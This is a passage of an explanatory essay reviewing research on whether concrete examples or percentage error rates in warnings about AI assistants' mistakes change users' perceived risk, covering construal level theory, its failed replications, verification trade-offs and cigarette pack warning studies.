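# Concrete Examples or Error Rates: Which Warnings About AI Advice Change Users' Perceived Risk

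## The two kinds of warning and what it means for one to work

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude give fluent answers, but some are wrong, and their developers commonly show users a short warning about this. These warnings matter more as people ask about more serious matters. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose assistant for health information or advice in the past year.

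A warning can be abstract, describing errors in general words or as a percentage, or concrete, showing one wrong answer and the harm that followed. The case for concrete warnings assumes that an example makes people see more risk than a number does, and that people who see more risk use AI advice more sensibly. These assumptions are independent, since an example could frighten people without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

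Take a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who has a sore back and asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe. The two drugs together raise the chance of serious bleeding, so a cheerful yes is a wrong answer that could put the patient in hospital. Say the company has tested the assistant on medication questions and found 4% of the answers wrong (an invented figure). It could put the risk to the patient in any of these ways:

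- "AI can make mistakes."
- "4% of this assistant's answers about medication are wrong."
- "A user on warfarin asked this assistant whether ibuprofen was safe. It answered yes. Four days later the user was in hospital with a bleeding stomach."

"AI can make mistakes" is a one-line disclaimer, a short general notice with no number or example. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical faults, such as wrong dates and made-up citations, and advises users to check important information, but it also gives no error rate. The sentence with the 4% is an error-rate statement, an abstract warning that gives the share of wrong answers as a percentage or a frequency ("4 in 100"). The story of the bleeding stomach is an example-based warning, which shows a particular wrong answer, in words or pictures, and usually its consequence. A company could also use a failure description, which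 describes the kinds of question the assistant tends to get wrong, such as those about drug interactions, and falls somewhere between abstract and concrete.

These notices all concern the same risk but contain different information, which complicates any comparison between them. The error-rate statement gives the frequency of errors without indicating how serious they are. The warfarin example shows what an error looks like and how serious it is, but a reader could assume that such errors occur in one answer in ten or one in a million.

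### Why a concrete warning might make a risk seem likelier

The usual argument comes from construal level theory, a social psychology theory about how people think of things that are not in front of them. Construal level means how abstractly or concretely a person thinks about something. In *The Association Between Psychological Distance and Construal Level*, Bar-Anan, Liberman and Trope (2006) give the example of a dog, which one can think of as an animal, a mammal, a dog or "our best friend Sparky". In *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages*, Sungur, Hartmann and van Koningsbruggen (2016) give an example for actions. "Being environmentally friendly" means recycling and cycling at a low, concrete level, and making the world a better place at a high, abstract one.

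The other concept is psychological distance, which is how far an event feels from oneself. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) measures this distance from the self, here and now, along four dimensions: time, space, social relation and "hypotheticality", meaning how unlikely or unreal the event is. Bar-Anan and colleagues contrast reading a paper at this moment, which is as near as an event can be, with Zeus reading a paper on Olympus 3,000 years ago, which is remote on every dimension. The argument for concrete warnings depends on hypotheticality, although likelihood is not obviously a kind of distance. If an unlikely event is a distant one, whatever makes an event feel near should also make it feel likely.

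According to the theory, people think about distant things abstractly because they know less about them. Someone meeting a friend tomorrow thinks of the café and the hour, but if the meeting is next year, they think of something more like "having a good time". Bar-Anan and colleagues add that people overgeneralise this pairing and associate concreteness with nearness even when they know as much about the distant thing as the near one. As a result, something described concretely seems closer in time, space and social relation, and more likely.

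Applied to a warning about AI, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The format is concrete. The warning names a drug, a user and a hospital.
2. The reader therefore thinks concretely, and pictures a bleeding stomach instead of an "inaccuracy".
3. Because the thought is concrete, the event feels near: something that could happen to this reader, this week.
4. Because the event feels near, it also feels likely, and the reader's estimate of the chance of harm goes up.

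According to the format-distance hypothesis, concrete formats make a risk feel closer, and so more likely, than abstract formats do. It predicts that even readers who would accept 4% as the true figure if asked will estimate a higher risk after reading the warfarin story than after reading "4%".

Every step could fail. Bar-Anan and colleagues call the research on the backward link, from construal to distance, relatively small, although it includes experiments in which people thought a disease more likely after imagining concrete symptoms. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) measured both concepts and found construal level unrelated to psychological distance in all three of its studies, which counts against step 3. The forward link also looks weak. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested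 it on 11,775 people and found that making an event less likely barely changed how abstractly they thought about it. Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, was 0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. That experiment did not test whether concrete warnings raise estimates of risk. But the backward link is supposed to be an overgeneralisation of the forward one, so if the forward link hardly exists, the backward link is probably weak too.

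Making a risk feel closer may also fail to change anything else. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories, with an AI's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert-written story on the same issue, this made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount for two issues, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but support for action rose by 0.16 for science funding and by 0.54 for satellite security.

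A concrete example could also raise perceived risk without making the risk feel nearer. Sungur and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which readers rated concretely written statements as truer than abstract ones. A patient who believes the warfarin story more than the percentage would therefore report a higher risk without feeling any nearer to it. So would a patient who had not realised how serious a wrong answer could be. To support the format-distance hypothesis, an experiment has to measure both felt nearness and estimated likelihood, not just find that the example was scarier.

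### Perceived risk, trust, verification and reliance

Suppose the example does what its designer hoped. There are at least four things it might have changed.

Perceived risk is a user's judgment of how likely and how serious harm from following the advice would be. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, define it in nearly the same way, as the user's judgment of how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In an experiment with 1,256 people and an AI financial adviser, Reani and colleagues measured trust separately from perceived risk, as confidence in the adviser's competence and as an emotional bond. They found that a more human-like adviser lowered perceived risk by raising both. Trust and perceived risk therefore tend to move in opposite directions, but they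 are different judgments. The patient on warfarin may trust the assistant and still consider a drug question risky, because an error, though rare, would be serious.

A user relies on advice when it changes what they decide to do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust and reliance are not linearly related, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A user with no pharmacist to ask at two in the morning may distrust the assistant and follow its advice anyway.

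Measures of trust and reliance can easily miss verification, the act of checking an answer against another source. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer but verify it, which takes extra effort. Many experiments record only whether the final decision agrees with the AI, so they can't distinguish a patient who took a pill after confirming the AI's answer with a pharmacist from one who took it without checking.

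Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, which takes some ability to tell the cases apart. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and they point to recent evidence that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Counting how often people follow the AI doesn't show this either. If an assistant is right 96% of the time, a user who accepts everything will also be right 96% of the time, but will accept every error.

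The same arithmetic shows how a warning can backfire. If a warning makes users warier in general, so that they reject a random tenth of the assistant's answers, they reject 10 out of every 100. On average, 0.4 of those are wrong and 9.6 are right. The designer could truthfully report that overreliance fell, but users would have given up 24 right answers for each wrong one they avoided.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the worse failure in patient care, because a wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose, while excessive caution is usually safe. That seems right for doses, but it is less clear when someone ignores correct advice to go to hospital.

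Ideally, a warning makes users more cautious when the AI is wrong, rather than wary of all its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty, measured verification separately for right and wrong answers. With one of the displays, participants clicked a link about 12% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, and they did roughly twice as many web searches when it was wrong. With no uncertainty display, there was no significant difference between right and wrong answers.

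### When checking pays

No user can check everything. A simple rule gives the point at which a check is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Accepting the answer unchecked costs p × L on average. Checking costs c, whatever the answer turns out to be. Provided that a check always catches the error in time, checking pays when

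p × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c / L.

In this invented example, the true chance of error is 4% for every question, and a check takes 5 minutes. Acting on a wrong medication answer does harm equivalent to losing 500 minutes, and following a wrong recipe wastes 30 minutes. The table shows the loss that readers with different beliefs expect from an unchecked answer, and what they do if they follow the rule.

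| Believed chance of error | Medication answer | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 minutes: no check | 0.15 minutes: no check |
| 4% (true) | 20 minutes: check | 1.2 minutes: no check |
| 30% | 150 minutes: check | 9 minutes: check |

The reader who believes the risk is 0.5% doesn't check the medication answer. Checking would take 5 minutes and avoid an expected loss of 20, so this reader loses an average of 15 minutes on every medication question. The reader who believes the risk is 30% rightly checks the medication answer, but also spends 5 minutes checking a recipe to avoid an expected loss of 1.2 minutes, which wastes 3.8 minutes each time. That loss is smaller per question, but a person who asks four cooking questions for every medical one loses about as much time by overestimating the risk as by underestimating it.

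Higher perceived risk is therefore not always a better result. A warning that raises someone's perceived risk from 0.5% to 4% has helped. One that raises it to 30% leads the same person to the right decision about the medication but the wrong one about the recipe, yet it would look more successful in an experiment that measures only perceived risk.

Readers don't need to believe the exact figure to follow the rule, though. With these numbers, the threshold c / L is 1% for medication and about 17% for recipes, so anyone whose belief lies between the two makes the right choice both times. A warning can even exaggerate the figure by a factor of two or three here without doing harm.

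Beliefs about L matter just as much, which is probably the best argument for examples. A reader may know the 4% figure but think that a wrong medication answer would waste an hour at most. For this reader, p × L is at most 2.4 minutes, so the check isn't worth it. Repeating the percentage won't help, but the story of the bleeding stomach might, because it can correct the reader's estimate of L without changing p.

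*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously. Users' own accounts give this some support. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interpretive study, 38% of participants said they always verify and 51% said they check selectively, depending on the situation. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the expected consequences of an error. One of them was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. People may well check less than they say.

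Two further facts matter when judging experiments: checks can miss errors, and sensible decisions can turn out badly. In Biswas's model, a check that catches a fraction e of wrong answers prevents an expected loss of only e × p × L, and in the medication case it stops being worthwhile once e falls to a quarter. A patient who can't understand the drug leaflet gains little from a warning to read it. Biswas also gives a case in which the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and the best policy is to accept its answers unchecked. Users who follow that policy still accept some bad answers, so they count as overreliant if reliance is judged by outcomes. Likewise, the cook who rightly skips the check gets a bad recipe one time in 25. Some overreliance therefore results from sensible decisions, and a warning that eliminated it would probably lead to more checking than the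 avoided errors justified.

### What else differs between concrete and abstract warnings

Even a well-measured difference between the effects of an example and a percentage may have little to do with concreteness, because the two kinds of warning usually differ in other ways too.

The most obvious difference between the two warnings is length. The warfarin story is about three times as long as the error-rate statement, so it holds the reader's attention for longer. The gap can be much wider in experiments. Zhou and colleagues compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards about AI risks. Each card came with a 5-second delay, and participants had to rate its importance and report whether they already knew the information. They also wrote a short reflection after each set of cards. The disclaimer group did none of this. If the card group then trusts the AI less, the cause could be the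 content of the cards or the time participants were made to spend thinking.

Emotional tone is harder to separate from concreteness. Examples of harm are frightening and percentages are mostly dull, but an abstract warning can also be alarming, such as "4% of answers could put you in hospital." Tone has already misled researchers in this field. Calderon and colleagues found that the answer options in their measure of abstract thinking also differed in how positive or negative they sounded. One of their experiments had produced an effect in the opposite direction to the theory (d = −0.27), which vanished once they controlled for this difference in tone.

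Examples also tend to be more relevant to the task. A story about warfarin applies directly to a patient taking it, whereas a company's error rate may cover everything from medicine to film trivia. But a concrete warning isn't always more relevant. For that patient, an error rate for medication questions would be more relevant than an example of a botched legal citation. Zhou and colleagues varied relevance by showing general cards to some participants and health-specific cards to others.

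The warnings also differ in whether they suggest what to do. The warfarin story implies that users should ask a pharmacist before combining drugs, while "4%" suggests no action. Health campaign researchers distinguish information about a threat from information about efficacy, meaning how to respond to the threat and whether one is able to. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which messages that appealed to fear worked better when they came with efficacy information. An example that ends with "check with your pharmacist" might change behaviour because of that advice, which could just as well follow a percentage.

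A fair test would hold all of this constant, so that the two warnings differed only in whether they described a particular case. Both would cover medication errors at the same length and in an equally alarming tone, end with the same advice, and preferably include the 4% figure. There seems to be no such experiment on users of AI systems.

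## Concrete thinking and risk estimates in psychology experiments

Psychologists have tested parts of the format-distance hypothesis without using AI systems or warnings. They prompt people to think concretely or abstractly, usually with a short exercise, and then ask them how likely various events are. If thinking concretely is enough to make an event seem more likely, the concrete group should give higher estimates, even though both groups answer the same questions.

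In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, Wakslak and Trope (2009) reported that people led to think abstractly gave lower probability estimates than people led to think concretely. Their series of studies induced each kind of thinking in several ways and asked for several kinds of probability judgment. Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), who built on this work in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, describe one of the exercises. Participants saw the names of ordinary things and gave either a broader or a narrower category for each. They then answered questions, one of which asked how likely a man called Jack was to find a credit-card offer in his mail.

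The effect appeared even when the exercise was unrelated to the events and took place in a separate context. This rules out many of the usual explanations for why an example might work better than a percentage. Naming dog breeds isn't frightening and tells people nothing about Jack's mail, so the higher estimates can't come from new information or from fear of the event described.

Wakslak and Trope's explanation is that people usually think abstractly about improbable events, as the theory predicts they do about anything distant, and so come to associate abstract thinking with improbability. Someone who is already thinking abstractly, for whatever reason, then takes this as a sign that an event is unlikely.

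### Estimating the chance of dying

Lermer and colleagues asked about causes of death to find out whether the same thing happens with risks as with Jack's credit-card offer, which is harmless. For their first study, they randomly assigned 93 students and alumni of a Bavarian university to three groups. One group named a broader category for each of 30 items (for "flower", an answer might be "plant"). Another group named a narrower one, such as "rose". The third group did no exercise.

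Everyone then estimated 12 risks of death within a year for a person in Germany. One was the risk of dying from any cause, and the rest were for specific causes, including concussion, flu, heart attack and cancer. Participants picked their answers from a scale of odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the official statistics. Concussion, for instance, kills about one person in a million in Germany each year.

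The concrete group gave higher estimates than the abstract group for all 12 risks. The difference was statistically significant for six and nearly so for three more. The concrete group's estimates were also significantly higher than those of people who had done no exercise, except for the rarest risks.

The concrete group's higher estimates were more accurate for common causes of death but less accurate for rare ones. All the groups overestimated the causes that kill at most one person in 100,000, and the concrete group overestimated them most. The abstract group came closer to the statistics and was about right on complications of medical treatment. The groups usually underestimated causes that kill at least one person in 1,000. The concrete group did better on these causes and was about right on heart attacks, though its estimates for most of the others were still too low.

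Concrete thinking therefore seems to raise risk estimates in general, which helps people who started too low and harms people who started too high. It didn't make anyone better at telling large risks from small ones. The same would apply to estimates of an AI assistant's errors. Suppose that thinking concretely triples every estimate (an invented factor) and that, as in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile above a 1% chance of error for medication and about 17% for recipes. A user who believes that 0.5% of answers are wrong moves to 1.5% and rightly starts checking medication answers. A user who believes that 10% are wrong was already making the right choice on both, but moves to 30% and wastes time checking recipes too.

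We can't tell from Lermer and colleagues' results which of these users is more typical. The largest risk they asked about was about 1 in 100, which is lower than an error rate of 4%, or 1 in 25. People might underestimate that error rate, as they did the common causes of death, but they could also overestimate it because the technology is new.

### One's own risk, and the risk managers

A warning is meant to change what readers think about their own risk, so Lermer and colleagues' second study is more relevant here than their first. They gave the same exercise to 115 students and alumni but asked them to estimate their own chance of dying from each cause, leaving out suicide for ethical reasons. The effect was weaker than in the first study. The concrete group still gave higher estimates than the abstract group on average, and for the unlikely and very unlikely causes, but not for the common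 ones.

Lermer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic optimism, the tendency to think that bad things happen to other people, may have partly overridden the effect. If so, that is a problem for concrete warnings. People in the first study underestimated the common risks, so those estimates needed raising, but concrete thinking did little to raise them when the question was about themselves.

The third study repeated the first with 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company, a firm that insures other insurers. This time the abstract and concrete groups' estimates did not differ, and both were higher than those of managers who had done no exercise. Lermer and colleagues concluded that the abstract exercise had failed and dropped that group from the accuracy analysis. Managers who had done no exercise were about right on all the rarest risks except flu, which they overestimated, while the concrete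 group overestimated all of them. Both groups underestimated the common risks, but the concrete group came closer, and the difference was significant for pneumonia and for the common risks taken together.

Lermer and colleagues suggest that the abstract exercise may have raised the managers' estimates by making them think concretely. In conversations after the study, many of the managers said they had been puzzled to find a category game in a survey about risk, and the researchers reason that people who are surprised, or who find a task difficult, think about it more deliberately and in more detail. They also suggest that people who work with probabilities every day may be harder to influence with such exercises.

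A simpler explanation, though, is that any odd exercise may make risk managers warier, whether or not it involves concrete thinking. Comparing the concrete group with the group that did no exercise can't rule this out, because the second group had neither thought concretely nor answered 30 strange questions. Only the comparison between the abstract and concrete groups isolates concreteness, and it showed no effect among the managers.

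The samples were also small. With about 30 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is around d = 0.7, which is larger than most effects in psychology. Studies this small also often overstate the effects they do detect. The same weakness applies to the managers, so a modest difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

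Even if the effect is real, it may not involve psychological distance, because the studies measured estimates of risk and not how near the deaths felt. Lermer and colleagues suggest that thinking abstractly dulls people's emotional reaction to a risk, which leads them to give lower estimates. They left testing this explanation to later research.

### From a frame of mind to the wording of a message

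None of these experiments tested a warning. They changed how people were thinking before the risk came up, then described the risk to everyone in the same words, whereas someone designing a warning would change the wording.

This difference leads to a testable prediction. If concrete warnings work by putting readers in a concrete frame of mind, the subject of the example shouldn't matter much. A detailed story about a ruined cake should raise the warfarin patient's estimate of medication errors about as much as the story of the bleeding stomach does. Anyone who doubts this probably expects examples to work in some other way, such as by informing or frightening readers.

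Some older experiments did vary the description of the event. Vrablicz (2021) summarises two of them in *What are the Odds?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. In a 1983 experiment by Sherman, Zehner and colleagues, people who read a detailed description of a future event thought it more probable than people who read an abstract one. In 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had some people read that a disease caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, and others that it caused disorientation and a malfunctioning nervous system. The people who read about the aches and headaches thought they were more likely to catch the disease.

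That is much closer to a warning than naming flowers is. But the two lists of symptoms differ in more than concreteness. Nearly everyone has had a headache and sore muscles, whereas few people know what a malfunctioning nervous system feels like. Participants may have found the familiar symptoms easier to imagine, or thought they were more common. An AI warning could have the same problem, since a subtle mistake in a tax calculation is harder to picture than a wrong recipe, however concretely the warning describes it.

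Lermer and colleagues mention another wording experiment, in which Chandran and Menon presented risks in terms of either a day or a year. People who read about what happens "every day" found the risk more probable, nearer, more threatening and more concrete. Because this small change in wording affected several judgments at once, it is hard to say which of them caused the others.

The format-distance hypothesis also requires that readers can accept a percentage and still feel that the event is more likely than the percentage implies. There is some evidence for this in an experiment by Windschitl and Weber, which Vrablicz describes. They told participants that the chance of rain was 5%, either in Madrid or in London, and participants felt that rain was more likely in London. A stated error rate therefore doesn't determine how likely an error feels, and an example printed beside it might well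 change that feeling. However, rain felt more likely in London because it fits people's idea of that city. By analogy, the warfarin story might work because it fits what people already believe about computers and medicine.

People also appear to connect likelihood with nearness. Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, asked 28 students at a university on the US East Coast about two friends with cats, one living 3 miles away and the other 3,000. One cat had a blood protein found in 85% of cats, and the other had a protein found in 15%. When asked to match the proteins to the cats, 71% of the students gave the rare one to the distant cat. In another study, 39 students read about a ten-round poker game in which a player gets one very common hand and one very rare one. Wakslak reports that, as predicted, they placed the rare hand in a later round.

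These results fit the claim that near events seem likely. However, students answering the cat question had to match a near cat and a far cat with a common protein and a rare one. They had no other information, so even a weak association could determine their answers. Someone judging a warning about medication has much better information. Wakslak also told participants the distance directly, and it remains to be shown that a concrete description makes an event feel near.

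### The multi-laboratory test

All this work relies on a theory that has recently done badly in large experiments. The largest project, by Calderon and colleagues, included four experiments, one of which tested likelihood. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions, 78 in all, ran the experiments. Each of the 11,775 participants was assigned to one experiment and saw either a near or a distant version.

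To measure abstract thinking, the researchers used a questionnaire that lists everyday activities and gives two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". A participant's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

The experiments on time and place repeated well-known studies from 1998 and 2006, whose authors supplied the original materials. The team found no suitable study to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so it adapted the same design. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined that a friend had asked for help moving house but would move only if a job application succeeded. The friend put the chance of success at either 95% or 5%.

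| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | A home just outside one's own city; one outside a faraway city | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | A person similar to oneself; a dissimilar one | none | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
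| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | none | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

A positive effect means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts. The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Only the effect of time was positive with an interval that excluded zero, and it was less than a tenth the size of the original effect. People who imagined doing things next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. As described earlier, the tone of the answer options explains the negative result for social distance.

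The questionnaire was probably sensitive enough to detect a difference. In earlier tests, when the lead researchers directly asked people to think about events in abstract or concrete terms, scores differed by d = 1.42. The project's selection of studies also favoured the theory, since it left out experiments that had already failed to replicate and those whose original results didn't fully support the prediction.

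The researchers also checked whether the distances felt different. Participants rated a 95% chance as much closer than a 5% chance (d = 1.98), but the question included an explanation that an event may feel close because it feels likely to happen. The ratings therefore mostly show that people understood the explanation, and are weak evidence that likely events feel near.

### Why the opposite path matters

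Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance leads people to think more abstractly. A concrete warning depends on the reverse effect, in which thinking about an event more concretely makes it seem closer, and either effect could exist without the other. For example, a vivid story could make an accident seem likely because it is frightening or easy to picture, even if people think about likely and unlikely accidents in equally concrete terms.

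However, the result undermines Wakslak and Trope's explanation, since abstraction can hardly become a sign of improbability if people don't think about improbable events abstractly. Their finding could still be correct but would need a different explanation.

Research on moral judgment gives some reason to distinguish the effects of psychological distance from those of exercises that prompt concrete or abstract thinking. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four large replications and found no systematic effect of distance in time on how harshly people judge wrongdoing. In a commentary on that work, Gong and Medin point out that results had been consistent with a different method, an exercise in which people think about either how to do things, which is concrete, or why to do them, which is abstract. The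 "how" groups condemned wrongdoing more harshly. But the original theory-based studies had found harsher judgments of *distant* wrongdoing, and because the theory links distance to abstract thinking, this would lead one to expect harsher judgments from the "why" groups. The exercise may therefore affect judgments even where distance doesn't, though perhaps not in the way the theory predicts.

### Earlier failures and the state of the literature

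The claim about likelihood was already in doubt before the multi-laboratory project. It comes mainly from Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), who reported seven experiments in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*. In one, people who thought an event improbable sorted objects into broader categories, which the researchers took as a sign of abstract thinking. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two of the seven in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events*, with 115 and 120 people compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect either time. According to the replication database FORRT, their analysis gave positive evidence that there was no effect, rather than just failing to find one. Vrablicz also tried to replicate the first of the seven experiments, without success.

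Much of the apparent support for the theory as a whole may come from selective publication. A 2015 meta-analysis of many studies found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. According to Vrablicz, only eight of its 310 effects came from experiments that varied likelihood, and seven of those were from the 2006 paper. So the evidence on likelihood, the dimension that matters most for warnings, came almost entirely from one team.

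Calderon and colleagues describe a later reanalysis of the same data by Maier and colleagues (2024), who used newer methods to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The estimated effect of distance on abstract thinking fell to nearly zero, whereas the original meta-analysts' correction had left a clearly positive effect, with a lower bound of 0.23. These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, but the multi-laboratory results are much closer to Maier and colleagues' estimate.

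Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. According to Calderon and colleagues' figures, the typical earlier experiment had 70 participants, but a researcher would need almost 32,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found for likelihood.

At least one critic predicted this outcome more than a year before data collection began. Replication Index's blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) argued that questionable research practices could explain the published results, and forecast that the multi-laboratory project would find negligible effects, below d = 0.2. All the effects in the direction the theory predicts were well below d = 0.2.

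*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported similar results from a broader check. It described replications of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with two and a half times as many participants. Nineteen of the replications failed. The average correlation was below 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2 at most. Because the studies were chosen at random, the failures can't be explained by the replicators picking weak studies.

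### The defence of the theory

A published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that the multi-laboratory project failed because it was badly run. It cites inattentive participants, people answering in a language that wasn't their own, translations that lost the intended meaning, and scenarios that were weak, confusing or differed in how pleasant they were. It adds that the checks on those scenarios did not test the ones participants had seen.

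Calderon and colleagues addressed some of this in their analyses. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had just read, which is a lot. Excluding them barely changed the estimates, although the interval for time then narrowly included zero. The effects did not vary noticeably between countries or languages, although they would be expected to if bad translations had hidden a real effect in some places. Laboratories where the distances felt more different to participants did not find larger effects either.

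That last comparison relies on the checks that the commentary criticises, and in this case the criticism is partly justified. The project had each participant rate a short version of a scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that the ratings would not depend on memory. These ratings measure how the scenario seems to someone reading it for the first time, but not how it felt to the people who spent several minutes answering questions about it.

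The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which found that distance in time makes people think more abstractly. This may be right, since Calderon and colleagues' own estimate for time rose from 0.08 to 0.12 when they allowed for how positive the answer options sounded. But a warning about AI errors doesn't involve distance in time. For the theory to apply to such warnings, concreteness must be linked to likelihood, and the theory's predictions about likelihood have failed in every replication described here. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

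Nobody seems to have directly replicated Wakslak and Trope's 2009 result either, though the case for concrete warnings depends on it most. The abstract of the 2025 audit doesn't name its 20 studies, so it is unclear whether this was among them. The best independent support comes from Lermer and colleagues' first two studies, which used a similar exercise and found that concrete thinkers gave higher risk estimates than abstract thinkers, but their third study found no difference. Given how other small studies of this theory have fared, a large replication would probably find a much smaller effect, or none.

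### Messages from artificial agents

One set of experiments on construal level did involve artificial agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, Kim and Duhachek (2020) reasoned that people see such agents as having no goals of their own, and so think more about how the agents do things than why. An agent's messages should therefore work better when they are concrete. In experiments with 1,668 people in total, messages from artificial agents were more persuasive when they dealt with how to do something than with why. The effect depended on whether people thought the agent could learn from its surroundings, so it may not carry over to today's assistants.

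Kim and Duhachek studied how well an agent's message persuades people to do what it recommends, while a warning is meant to make people doubt what an assistant recommends. Their result therefore doesn't prove that AI warnings should be concrete, and it bears more on the advice itself. An assistant that tells the patient on warfarin how many ibuprofen tablets to take, and when, may be more persuasive than one that explains why managing pain is important, and it would be just as persuasive when the advice was dangerous.

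## Pictures, stories and specific details in warnings about other risks

Other researchers have varied the message instead of the reader's frame of mind, in warnings about smoking, investments, infections and the social harms of AI. They compared pictures with words, specific statements with general ones, risks split into parts with undivided risks, and stories with statistics. Concrete versions often produce a stronger reaction, but they don't reliably make people think the harm is more likely, and one kind of detail makes it seem less likely.

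### Pictures, words and distance

A picture is about as concrete as a message can be. The word "dog" covers every dog, while a photograph shows one animal with a particular coat. Amit, Algom and colleagues (2009) argue in *Thou Shalt Not Make Unto Thee Any Graven Image* that people therefore associate pictures with near things and words with distant ones. The title refers to the biblical ban on images of God, whom believers may still describe in words. The researchers suggest that a picture would conflict with God's remoteness.

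They first checked that words make people think more abstractly than pictures do. Participants sorted items for a camping trip, a house move and a yard sale into as few categories as felt comfortable. Some saw the items as words and others as pictures. The picture group made almost twice as many categories, which the researchers took as a sign of more concrete thinking.

Other experiments measured response speed. Israeli participants saw a shekel or a dollar, as either a picture or a word, and pressed a key to identify it. They recognised the shekel faster from its picture than from its name, but the dollar faster from its name. The pattern was similar for distance in time. People responded faster to pictures of modern objects, such as a car, than to pictures of old ones, such as a carriage, but faster to the words for old objects than to the words for modern ones.

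Amit and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain this, because a familiar object should be quicker to recognise in either form. But Israelis handle shekels every day and may come across the dollar mostly as a word, in prices and news reports. A third experiment avoids this problem by using the same objects at both distances. The researchers placed a word or a drawing at the near or far end of two converging lines, which look like a road running into the distance. Pictures again had an advantage when they seemed near.

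These results are only distantly related to warnings, because recognising a coin quickly is different from feeling that an event is close, and none of the experiments dealt with likelihood. For the finding to apply to AI advice, readers would have to take ease of recognition as a sign that an event is near, and nearness as a sign that it is likely. The second step relies on construal level theory, which has done badly in recent replications.

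An assistant's mistakes are also hard to show in a picture, because they usually consist of words and the user would have to read a screenshot. A developer could show a consequence instead, such as a patient in a hospital bed, but the same photograph would fit warnings about many other risks.

### Graphic warnings on cigarette packs

Researchers have tested pictures much more extensively on cigarette packs, comparing pictorial warnings with text-only ones in dozens of experiments. More than 100 countries and jurisdictions now require pictorial warnings, which often show diseased organs.

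Two meta-analyses combine this work. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) covered 37 studies with 33,613 participants and outcomes ranging from attention to intentions. *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (Noar, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) updated the search and focused on how people judge and react to risk, using 57 samples and 42,854 participants. Many of the studies appear in both, so the second is only partly independent of the first.

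The table gives the effects as Cohen's d. A positive number means that pictures produced more of the outcome than text alone.

| Outcome | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Catching attention | 0.79 | not covered |
| Thinking about the warning's content | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Fear, disgust and other negative emotions | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Anger or irritation at the warning | 0.50 | not covered |
| Perceived likelihood of harm | 0.02 | 0.03 |
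| Perceived severity of harm | not pooled | 0.16 |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 | not covered |

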